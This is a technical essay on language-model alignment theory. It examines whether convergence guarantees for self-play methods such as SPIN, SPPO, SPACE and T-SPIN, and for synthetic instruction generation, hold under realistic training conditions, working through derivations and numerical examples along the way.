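# Do convergence guarantees for self-play and synthetic-data alignment hold in practice?

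## How models are trained on their own output, and what a convergence guarantee says

Self-play alignment and synthetic-data alignment adapt a language model to human intentions with little new human labelling. In self-play alignment, the model learns from comparisons that include answers from an earlier version of itself. In synthetic-data alignment, a model writes the training instructions, the training answers or both. Developers use these methods mainly because human demonstrations and preference labels are expensive. Several of the papers that introduced these methods contain a proof that training converges, either to the distribution of good demonstrations or to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

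How much we can learn from a convergence proof about a real training run depends on the theorem's conclusion and assumptions. A rising benchmark score does not show that either holds in that run. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, distinguish the theoretical guarantee from benchmark gains for a method called Direct Nash Optimization. The theory implies that each exact update produces a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with the previous one, but not that benchmark scores rise from one iteration to the next.

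### Policies, demonstrations and KL divergence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a response $y$ is the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_{<j}$ are the tokens before position $j$, and $\theta$ are the parameters that training adjusts. This distribution over responses is called the policy.

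After pretraining on a large body of text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce demonstrations: prompts paired with good responses. Theory treats those responses as samples from a data distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$. SFT then minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

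where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The loss is high when the policy gives little probability to what the demonstrator wrote. A response with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and a response with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6.

The usual measure of how far one distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

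$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. The order of $p$ and $q$ matters. If $p$ splits two responses 80/20 and $q$ splits them 50/50, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is 0.193 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is 0.223. If $q$ gives zero probability to a response that $p$ sometimes produces, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is infinite.

In their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out that minimizing the SFT loss is equivalent to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \| \pi_\theta)$. In theory, then, ordinary SFT already leads to $p_{\text{data}}$. A self-play theorem with $p_{\text{data}}$ as its target describes another way to reach the same distribution, so the case for using self-play has to rest on what happens when training falls short of the ideal.

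### Learning from comparisons: the DPO loss

Annotators can also compare two responses and mark the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of such choices, gives each response a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to estimate these scores. They then train the policy to raise the expected score of its responses, with a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model.

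Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The best policy under the penalized objective has a known form: it multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the total is one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Let $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stand for how far training has moved the log-probability of a response from its reference value. Putting the difference in scores into the Bradley–Terry model then yields the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss:

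$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing one. When training starts from the reference policy, $h_\theta$ is zero for both responses and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$, but only to 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. A larger $\beta$ therefore lets the loss fall with less movement away from the reference, so it acts as a regularization strength. Papers on self-play often write $\beta$ as $\lambda$.

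The DPO loss depends only on responses that appear in the comparisons, and only on the gap between winner and loser. Zeng and colleagues show why this matters with a three-response example. The reference policy splits its probability evenly between the first two responses and gives none to the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first beats the second. A policy that puts 10% on the first response and 90% on the third minimizes the loss, although no comparison includes the third.

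### Three families of methods

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes self-play that imitates demonstrations from self-play that relies on a preference judge. The best-known imitation method is SPIN, which *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In each iteration, the current policy answers the prompts of an existing SFT dataset, and each demonstration counts as the winner over the model's own answer. Training then minimizes a loss, usually the DPO loss with the current policy as reference. The reference stays frozen during the iteration and takes on the newly trained weights at its end (*NeMo-Aligner*, Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The intuition is that once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, there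 is no difference left to learn from. The demonstrations need not come from people. Chen and colleagues refer to human-annotated data, but their experiments used UltraChat200k, a set of dialogues that OpenAI's models had generated.

Other methods replace the demonstrations with a judge that decides which of the model's own answers is better. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, SPPO, in which the current policy writes several answers to each prompt and a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. Training raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the margin. The target is the Nash equilibrium of a preference game. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines this game as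 one between two policies, where each policy's payoff is the probability that its response wins the comparison. A Nash equilibrium is a policy that wins at least half the time against every rival. The game allows for preferences that no single score can represent. For example, Zeng and colleagues show that three annotators, each with a consistent ranking, can collectively favour A over B, B over C and C over A by two to one each time.

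In synthetic instruction generation, a model writes the prompts as well as the responses. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced the basic loop in *Self-Instruct*. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks by hand. At each step, they prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions from the task pool, six written by humans and two by the model, to generate new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks it generated the label first, because inputs written first tended to fall under a single label. A filter admitted an instruction only if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap, was below 0.7 against every instruction already in the pool. It also removed duplicates and instructions that mentioned things like images. After many rounds the pool held 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances, which Wang and colleagues used for supervised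 fine-tuning of the same GPT-3 model.

One author checked 200 instances by hand and found that the instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. Nothing in the loop pulls the data toward real users' requests or toward correct answers. Proofs about such data therefore need to address how far the synthetic instructions differ from real users' requests, and whether repeated rounds lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity over generations.

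### Five claims behind one word

A convergence proof treats one iteration as a rule that turns the current policy $\pi_t$ into the next policy $\pi_{t+1}$. It also names a target $\pi^*$, such as $p_{\text{data}}$ or a Nash equilibrium. "Convergence" can then mean any of the following:

1. The target is a fixed point. A policy that already equals $\pi^*$ stays there after another iteration.
2. The target is the only fixed point. Training cannot come to rest anywhere else.
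3. The iterates approach the target. The distance between $\pi_t$ and $\pi^*$ shrinks to zero as iterations accumulate.
4. They approach it at a stated rate. A formula bounds the distance after $T$ iterations.
5. The final model gets there. The guarantee holds for the last policy and not merely for an average of all the policies along the way.

Training can fail to reach $p_{\text{data}}$ even when $p_{\text{data}}$ is a fixed point. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and $p_{\text{data}}$ chooses A 80% of the time, so the odds of A are four to one. Suppose also that each iteration sets the new odds to 16 divided by the old odds. Odds of 4 stay the same, since 16/4 = 4, and no other odds do, so $p_{\text{data}}$ is the only fixed point among policies that use both responses. If the initial policy chooses A half the time, its odds are 1, so the next policy has odds of 16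 and chooses A 94% of the time. The one after that has odds of 16/16 = 1, which is 50% again, and training alternates between these two policies forever. Averaging them gives a policy that chooses A 72% of the time, which still doesn't match the 80% in $p_{\text{data}}$.

This rule is the update that Chen and colleagues derive for SPIN under ideal conditions, with $\lambda$ set to 1/2. With $\lambda = 2$ and the same starting point, the share of A goes from 50% to 67%, 74%, and 77%, and continues to rise toward 80%. The two cases have the same fixed point and differ only in regularization strength.

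Researchers met the same problem earlier in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a discriminator. Chen and colleagues name GANs as a relative of SPIN. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) presents a GAN with one parameter per player in which training without regularization fails to converge to the equilibrium. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) extends the example to a newer loss, where the equilibrium is unique but training circles around it. Some later work on self-play fine-tuning splits the convergence claim in two. *SPACE* (2025), which modifies SPIN's loss, offers separate guarantees for reaching the target distribution ("achievability") and for staying there ("maintainability").

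Convergence rates matter because training runs are short. Chen and colleagues trained for four iterations, and Tsai and colleagues for three. A theorem that proves only eventual convergence doesn't show whether so few iterations achieve anything. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, distinguish linear rates, such as $0.9^T$, from polynomial ones, such as $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of iterations. After 50 iterations, the linear expression is smaller, at 0.005 compared with 0.02, but after three it is larger, at 0.73 compared with 0.33.

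The guarantee that Wu and colleagues prove for SPPO applies to the average policy, a uniform mixture of the policies from every iteration. To use that mixture, a developer would have to keep every past model and pick one at random for each prompt, which Zhou and colleagues consider impractical for large networks. Developers deploy a single model instead, and the guarantee does not automatically extend to it.

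### The assumptions to watch for

Realizability is the assumption that some setting of the model's parameters produces exactly the distribution the theorem requires. Li and colleagues list it as a formal assumption, and Chen and colleagues introduce it in their theorems with "suppose".

Exact minimization means that every iteration finds the global minimum of its loss. In practice, training takes a limited number of gradient steps toward that minimum, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the remaining errors accumulate over iterations.

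Many theorems also assume unlimited samples, since their losses are averages over all prompts and responses. The SPIN algorithm, however, uses a finite set of demonstrations and samples one response from the model for each.

Coverage means that the responses the target policy would give appear often enough in the training data. In the theory that Tsai and colleagues summarize, a "concentrability coefficient" expresses this condition, and the error bound is informative only when the coefficient is small.

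A fixed target stays the same in every iteration. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), which proposes another variant of SPIN, keeps its expert-annotated data fixed and leaves targets that change over time to future work.

A correct judge's preferences match those of the people the model should serve. SPPO takes its preferences from a 0.4-billion-parameter model, and Tsai and colleagues use GPT-4o in their main runs. SPIN has no separate judge, but its loss treats the demonstration as the winner of every comparison, even though, as Li and colleagues observe, the model's own answer is sometimes just as good or better.

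## Proofs that self-play recovers the demonstration data

Chen and colleagues prove that $p_{\text{data}}$ is a fixed point of SPIN, and that any other policy fails to minimize the training loss for at least some values of $\lambda$. They do not prove that repeated training approaches $p_{\text{data}}$. Whether it does depends on $\lambda$, and their formula for one exact update is enough to work out when it does.

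### From a two-player game to a single loss

SPIN starts from a game between a discriminator, which tries to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses, and a generator, which tries to produce responses that pass for demonstrations. Let $\pi_t$ be the current policy. The discriminator is a function $f$ that gives each response a score, and training chooses it so that demonstrations score higher than responses from $\pi_t$:

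$$f_{t+1} = \arg\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}},\; y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

The function $\ell$ is convex and decreasing, so a wider gap in scores means a smaller loss. The linear loss, $\ell(z) = -z$, is the simplest choice, but it has no lower limit, so the scores can grow without bound. Chen and colleagues therefore use the logistic loss, $\ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$, which flattens out as the gap grows.

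The generator is the next policy. Its responses should score highly under $f_{t+1}$, but a KL penalty keeps it close to the current policy:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f_{t+1}(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

This is the same kind of problem as the penalized objective behind DPO, and its solution has the same form:

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(f_{t+1}(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

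If one response scores a point higher than another, the update multiplies its relative probability by 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

A network may have no parameter setting that produces $\hat\pi$. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only discriminators of the form $f(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}$. When one puts such a discriminator into the formula for $\hat\pi$, the factor $\pi_t$ cancels and the result is $\pi_\theta$ itself. The network that discriminates best is then already the next generator. As Zeng and colleagues point out in their account of SPIN, this choice also merges the two updates into one. With $h_\theta$ as in the DPO loss and $\pi_t$ as its reference policy, the loss for the whole iteration is

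$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\lambda\,[\,h_\theta(y) - h_\theta(y')\,]\big)\Big]$$

With the logistic $\ell$, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The main convergence result of Chen and colleagues is Theorem 5.2. It assumes that $\ell$ is convex and never increases, that its slope at zero is negative, and that some parameter setting produces $p_{\text{data}}$. The theorem has two halves:

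- Sufficiency: if $\pi_t = p_{\text{data}}$, the current parameters are a global minimum of the loss for every $\lambda \geq 0$.
- Necessity: if $\pi_t \neq p_{\text{data}}$, there exists some $\lambda$ for which the current parameters are not a global minimum.

The proof of sufficiency uses the fact that swapping $y$ and $y'$ leaves the expected loss unchanged when demonstrations and model responses have the same distribution. The expected loss is therefore an average of terms $\tfrac12[\ell(u) + \ell(-u)]$. Since $\ell$ is convex, each term is at least $\ell(0)$, the loss of the unchanged policy.

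For necessity, the proof compares the loss at $p_{\text{data}}$ with the loss at the current policy. The two are equal at $\lambda = 0$. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the loss at $p_{\text{data}}$ changes at the rate

$$\ell'(0)\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \| \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \| p_{\text{data}})\big]$$

This is negative whenever the distributions differ. For a small enough $\lambda$, $p_{\text{data}}$ thus has a lower loss than the current policy.

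How small $\lambda$ must be depends on the current policy. In the earlier two-response example, A has probability 80% under $p_{\text{data}}$ and 50% under the initial policy. With logistic loss, $p_{\text{data}}$ has a lower loss than the initial policy for $\lambda$ up to about 2.4. At $\lambda = 3$, its loss is 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the initial policy. A smaller increase in the probability of A would still reduce the loss at $\lambda = 3$, but the proof compares only $p_{\text{data}}$ and the current policy.

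Chen and colleagues take the theorem to mean that optimization stops only at $p_{\text{data}}$. Even on that reading, it limits where training can come to rest and leaves open whether training ever does so. Theorem 5.4 is more informative because it gives the result of one iteration. It assumes logistic loss, exact minimization, and a network that can produce the resulting policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

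The formula comes from comparing any two responses $y$ and $y'$. In training, $y$ is the demonstration and $y'$ is the model's answer with probability $a = p_{\text{data}}(y)\,\pi_t(y')$, and the roles are reversed with probability $b = p_{\text{data}}(y')\,\pi_t(y)$. If $z$ is the score of $y$ minus the score of $y'$, these two cases add $a\,\ell(z) + b\,\ell(-z)$ to the loss, and this sum is smallest at $z = \log(a/b)$. The score that minimizes the loss is therefore $\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}$ plus a constant for the prompt, whatever the value of $\lambda$. SPIN sets this score equal to $\lambda h_\theta(y)$, so dividing by $\lambda$ gives the exponent $1/\lambda$ in the theorem.

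### When exact updates converge

Chen and colleagues observe that the update raises the probability of responses the model gives too rarely and lowers the probability of those it gives too often. They conclude that training "naturally converges" to $p_{\text{data}}$. The update moves these probabilities in the right direction but can overshoot. The condition below follows from Theorem 5.4, although Chen and colleagues do not state it.

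Let $e_t$ be the log-ratio $\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}}{\pi_t}$ for one response minus the same log-ratio for another. It is zero for every pair of responses when the policy matches $p_{\text{data}}$. Taking logarithms in Theorem 5.4 gives

$$e_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) e_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_T = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{T} e_0$$

The error shrinks only if $1 - 1/\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $\lambda > 1/2$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the policy approaches $p_{\text{data}}$ from one side. At exactly 1, it reaches $p_{\text{data}}$ in one iteration. Between 1/2 and 1, it overshoots by less each time. At 1/2, it alternates between two policies forever, as in the earlier example, and below 1/2, each overshoot is larger than the last. The table shows the share of A under exact updates when $p_{\text{data}}$ is 0.8 and training starts from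 0.5.

| $\lambda$ | Error multiplied by | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.910 | 0.684 | 0.858 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.999999 | less than $10^{-48}$ | almost exactly 1 |

Both halves of Theorem 5.2 hold in the last row. For logistic loss, any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 satisfies the necessity half at every policy other than $p_{\text{data}}$, because the loss at $p_{\text{data}}$ is a convex function of $\lambda$ and reaches the lowest possible value at $\lambda = 1$. So $p_{\text{data}}$ is the only policy where training with $\lambda = 0.1$ could stop, but exact training moves further away from it in every iteration.

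Chen and colleagues also used this value. Their appendix sets the coefficient, there called $\beta$, to 0.1 for the first three iterations and 5.0 for the fourth and last. Exact updates with these values would multiply the initial error by $-9$ three times and then by 0.8, or by about $-583$ in total. In the two-response example, the final policy would choose A practically every time. Chen and colleagues say they raised the coefficient because the model was close to convergence, and they note that a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable. Under the formula, however, a larger $\lambda$ is also necessary from the start.

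The published models did not swing between extremes in this way, since their average benchmark score rose a little in each iteration. Most likely, they avoided these swings because training stopped far short of the exact minimum. In the first iteration, Chen and colleagues made two passes over 50,000 pairs in batches of 64, or about 1,560 gradient steps, with a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. They reduced that rate to $10^{-7}$ for the last two iterations. From the second iteration on, they also mixed in responses from the previous iteration, whereas Theorem 5.4 assumes that all the losing responses come from $\pi_t$.

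Theorem 5.4 therefore cannot explain why those runs were stable. Small, incomplete updates can be stable at $\lambda = 0.1$, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Zeng and colleagues note that even the ordinary SFT loss cannot be minimized exactly for non-convex policy classes, which include neural networks, and that they know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance.

### What one demonstration per prompt does to the loss

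Theorem 5.4 also needs more data than SPIN has. In the proof, the loss has a finite minimum because each pair of responses occurs in both orders. Comparisons that favour $y$ over $y'$ have weight $a$, those that favour $y'$ over $y$ have weight $b$, and the loss is minimised at a score difference of $\log(a/b)$. In practice, SPIN has one demonstration for each prompt and samples one response from the model. If the two differ, the pair occurs in only one order, so in effect $b = 0$ and $\log(a/b)$ is infinite.

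The loss on such a pair is $\log(1 + e^{-\lambda[h_\theta(y) - h_\theta(y')]})$. It falls as the gap between the demonstration and the model's answer widens, but never reaches zero. A network flexible enough to treat every prompt separately has no best parameter setting, because it can always lower the loss by widening the gaps.

The value of $\lambda$ determines how far the policy moves before the loss becomes small. The loss on one pair falls from 0.69 to 0.01 when the gap reaches $4.6/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 5$, the ratio of the demonstration's probability to that of the model's answer must grow by a factor of 2.5, and with $\lambda = 0.1$, by a factor of about $10^{20}$. A larger $\lambda$ slows the movement, but the loss still has no minimum at a finite gap.

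Real networks share parameters across prompts. A style of answer that wins on one prompt may lose on a similar one, and such conflicts can restore a finite minimum. The policy at that minimum depends on how the network generalizes between prompts, which the assumptions of Theorem 5.4 do not cover.

SFT has a similar weakness, since with one demonstration per prompt its loss is lowest when the policy gives that demonstration probability one. But the SFT loss on an example falls only when the demonstration becomes more likely. The SPIN loss, like the DPO loss in the earlier three-response example, can fall while the demonstration becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the model's own answer falls by a larger factor.

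### Does the loss become constant near the target?

*SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* instead attribute instability in SPIN to the model's responses becoming more like the demonstrations as it improves. If a response $y'$ is identical to the demonstration $y$, the terms $h_\theta(y)$ and $h_\theta(y')$ cancel, and the loss equals $\ell(0)$ for any parameters. Every policy is then optimal, so the loss does not keep the model at $p_{\text{data}}$.

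This reasoning is correct for a pair of identical responses, but two samples from the same distribution often differ. In the two-response example, with the model and $p_{\text{data}}$ both at 80%, a demonstration and a sampled response match 68% of the time. Two long free-form answers would almost never match. For a policy that has reached $p_{\text{data}}$, one has to average the loss over all pairs of samples from $p_{\text{data}}$, and this average depends on $\ell$.

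The objection holds for a linear loss. When the distributions match, $h_\theta(y)$ and $h_\theta(y')$ have the same average, so the expected loss is the same for every policy. Theorem 5.2 permits linear losses, but in that case its sufficiency half is true only in the weak sense that $p_{\text{data}}$ is a minimum, as is every other policy. *SPACE* reaches the same result differently, by writing the SPIN loss as a difference of two separate terms, $\ell(\lambda h_\theta(y)) - \ell(\lambda h_\theta(y'))$, which averages to zero for every policy once the distributions match. But the actual SPIN loss, as given in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, applies $\ell$ to the difference between the two log-ratios.

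The logistic loss, by contrast, is strictly convex, so $\tfrac12[\ell(u) + \ell(-u)]$ is larger than $\ell(0)$ unless $u$ is zero. If the distributions match, any change in the relative probabilities of the responses raises the expected loss, so the current policy is the only minimum. In the example, moving from 80% back to 50% raises the loss by 0.07 when $\lambda = 1$, but by only 0.0008 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

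So the minimum exists but is very shallow when $\lambda$ is small, and training has to find it from a finite sample. Suppose the model already matches $p_{\text{data}}$, with A's share at 80%, and the training set contains 1,000 pairs for this prompt. On average, A is the demonstration and B the model's answer in 160 pairs, and the roles are reversed in another 160. The exact update changes the log-odds of A by the logarithm of the ratio between these two counts, divided by $\lambda$, so any chance difference between them moves the model away from $p_{\text{data}}$. The logarithm has a standard deviation of about 0.11. With $\lambda = 2$, a typical update leaves the share of A between 79% and 81%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the typical range is 57% to 92%, and the next exact update multiplies the new error by $-9$.

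The two papers therefore correctly predict problems near $p_{\text{data}}$, but their explanation needs correcting for logistic loss. The average training signal falls to zero there, as it does at any minimum, but the sampling noise remains, and a small $\lambda$ amplifies it.

### Classifying each response separately

*SPACE* replaces the comparison between two responses with a separate classification of each one, a technique from statistics called noise-contrastive estimation. The classifier has to decide whether a response is a demonstration or a sample from the current policy. If training uses $\mu$ model responses for every demonstration, the loss is

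$$L_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x) + \mu\,\pi_t(y|x)}\right] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \frac{\mu\,\pi_t(y'|x)}{\pi_\theta(y'|x) + \mu\,\pi_t(y'|x)}\right]$$

The first fraction is the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration, and the second is its probability that a response came from the model. In the main experiments, $\mu$ is 1.

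This loss still constrains the policy when the two responses are identical. If $y' = y$ and $\mu = 1$, the loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ gives that response the same probability as $\pi_t$. Doubling the probability raises the loss on the pair from 1.39 to 1.50, whereas the SPIN loss stays at 0.69.

*SPACE* states in Theorem 2, its "achievability" result, that its loss is minimized when $\pi_\theta = p_{\text{data}}$. The proof rewrites the loss, up to a constant, as a weighted average of KL divergences between the ideal classifier's predictions and the trained classifier's predictions. These divergences are all zero only if $\pi_\theta = p_{\text{data}}$. The argument works for any current policy that gives some probability to every response in $p_{\text{data}}$, so exact minimization reaches $p_{\text{data}}$ in one iteration. By Theorem 5.4, SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ does the same. With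 exact updates, SPACE therefore has an advantage over SPIN only when SPIN's $\lambda$ is badly chosen. In the example with 1,000 pairs, noise also affects SPACE and SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ similarly, giving each a typical error of about 0.11 in log-odds after one update.

The "maintainability" result, Theorem 3, states that a policy equal to $p_{\text{data}}$ stays equal to it after the next iteration. This already follows from Theorem 2, which holds for any starting point. *SPACE* proves it separately by assuming that matching distributions give $y' = y$, the same step that led to the objection against SPIN. The step is harmless here because each term of the SPACE loss involves only one of the two responses, so only their separate distributions matter. The SPIN loss depends on both responses at once, so replacing $y'$ with $y$ changes the result.

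*SPACE* also gives a formula for the gradient, which shows how training changes the probability of each response. In the appendix derivation, the size of the change is proportional to $p_{\text{data}} - \pi_\theta$, so training slows as the new policy approaches $p_{\text{data}}$. The main text's formula has the old policy $\pi_t$ in place of $\pi_\theta$. The two formulas agree at the start of an iteration, but only the appendix version becomes zero when the new policy reaches $p_{\text{data}}$.

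None of this removes the problem of having one demonstration per prompt. If the network can fit each prompt separately, the SPACE loss is lowest when the demonstration has a probability of one, as in SFT. But the loss flattens out early. Once the demonstration is 100 times as likely as it was under $\pi_t$, its term in the loss has already fallen from 0.69 to 0.01. Unlike SPIN's loss, SPACE's also penalizes any fall in the demonstration's own probability.

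### Comparing with the initial policy

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* keeps the comparison between responses but adds a third response, $y_0$, from the policy at the start of training. Its method, T-SPIN, has the loss

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha \log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}\big) + \beta\, \ell\big(\alpha \log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0|x)}\big)\Big]$$

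The first term favours the demonstration over the current model's response. The second favours the current response over the initial one, and the paper argues that this comparison still guides training after the first stops providing a signal. $\alpha$ replaces $\lambda$, and $\beta$ weights the second term. The defaults are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, with $\beta = 0$ in the first iteration, when the current and initial policies are the same.

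T-SPIN also removes $\pi_t$ from inside the loss. It derives its generator update with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely, instead of SPIN's penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$. The motivation is that SPIN scores a response by how much its probability has changed, while the model generates responses according to the probability itself. Suppose one response rises from 1% to 4% and another falls from 50% to 40%. SPIN gives the first a higher score, although the model still produces the second ten times as often.

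This mismatch is useful for a method that aims to match $p_{\text{data}}$, because a demonstration is one draw from $p_{\text{data}}$, which may well give the model's answer a higher probability. Removing the reference policy changes the target. If $\pi_t$ already equals $p_{\text{data}}$, the first term of the T-SPIN loss is smallest when all responses are equally likely, by the same symmetry argument as before. The second term does not correct this in general. In the two-response example, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and an initial policy at 50%, one exact update takes a policy from 80% to 54%.

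Starting from 50%, exact updates give 80%, 54%, 75% and 59%, approaching 67% in shrinking swings. Without the second term, the policy would alternate between 50% and 80% forever. Comparison with the initial policy therefore stabilizes training in this example, as intended, but at a policy other than $p_{\text{data}}$. This calculation follows from the loss but is not a result in the paper. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* formally derives the solution for the generator and an expression for the gradient, neither of which identifies the policy that training approaches. As with SPIN, short training from $\pi_t$ may keep a real model far from these exact solutions.

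### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues offer the only result in this group that bounds the distance from the target after a given number of iterations. They treat self-play as adversarial imitation learning, in which a reward function learns to separate expert behaviour from the model's behaviour and the policy learns to earn a high reward. For a policy $\pi$ and a reward $r$, the payoff is the average advantage of the demonstrations:

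$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]\Big]$$

The reward player tries to make $J$ large and the policy tries to make it small. In each iteration, both change gradually: a penalty of strength $\zeta$ holds the reward near its previous version, and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ does the same for the policy. Let $\bar\pi$ and $\bar r$ be the averages of all the policies and rewards over $K$ iterations. Theorem 4.4 bounds the duality gap between them:

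$$\max_{r} J(\bar\pi, r) - \min_{\pi} J(\pi, \bar r) \;\leq\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(D + B)\,R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt{K}}\right)$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the reward that any response may receive. $D$ is the largest KL divergence from $p_{\text{data}}$ to any policy that the network can produce, and $B$ measures the spread of the possible rewards. $\mathcal{O}$ omits a constant factor.

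A small gap means that no allowed reward function can separate the averaged policy much from the demonstrations. If the reward class contains every function within the limits, $\max_r J(\bar\pi, r)$ is $2R_{\max}$ times the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The theorem therefore bounds how far the averaged policy is from $p_{\text{data}}$. Because of the square root, reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many iterations. The bound guarantees little for runs of three or four iterations unless $(D+B)R_{\max}^2$ is already small.

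One step of the proof uses $D$ to limit the KL divergence from an arbitrary policy, although Li and colleagues define $D$ only for divergences from $p_{\text{data}}$. This affects the bound on the full gap, but not the part about closeness to the demonstrations, which needs only the comparison with $p_{\text{data}}$.

The theorem does not cover SPIN as Chen and colleagues ran it. It requires a linear loss function, but SPIN uses the logistic loss. It also requires rewards bounded by $R_{\max}$, but SPIN's reward is $\lambda$ times a log-ratio of probabilities, which can be arbitrarily large. Finally, the theorem sets $\beta = \sqrt{K}/D$, so the regularization gets stronger as the planned number of iterations $K$ increases.

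To obtain bounded rewards, Li and colleagues penalize the squares of the rewards, with a coefficient $c$, on demonstrations and model responses alike. The resulting objective measures a form of $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. The best reward is then

$$r^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x) - \pi(y|x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y|x) + \pi(y|x)}$$

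which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. For a response with probability $10^{-3}$ under $p_{\text{data}}$ and $10^{-12}$ under the model, SPIN's ideal discriminator gives a score of 20.7. The $\chi^2$ reward stays just below $1/c$. A smaller $R_{\max}$ tightens the bound in Theorem 4.4, although part of this gain is only a change of units, since halving every reward also halves $J$.

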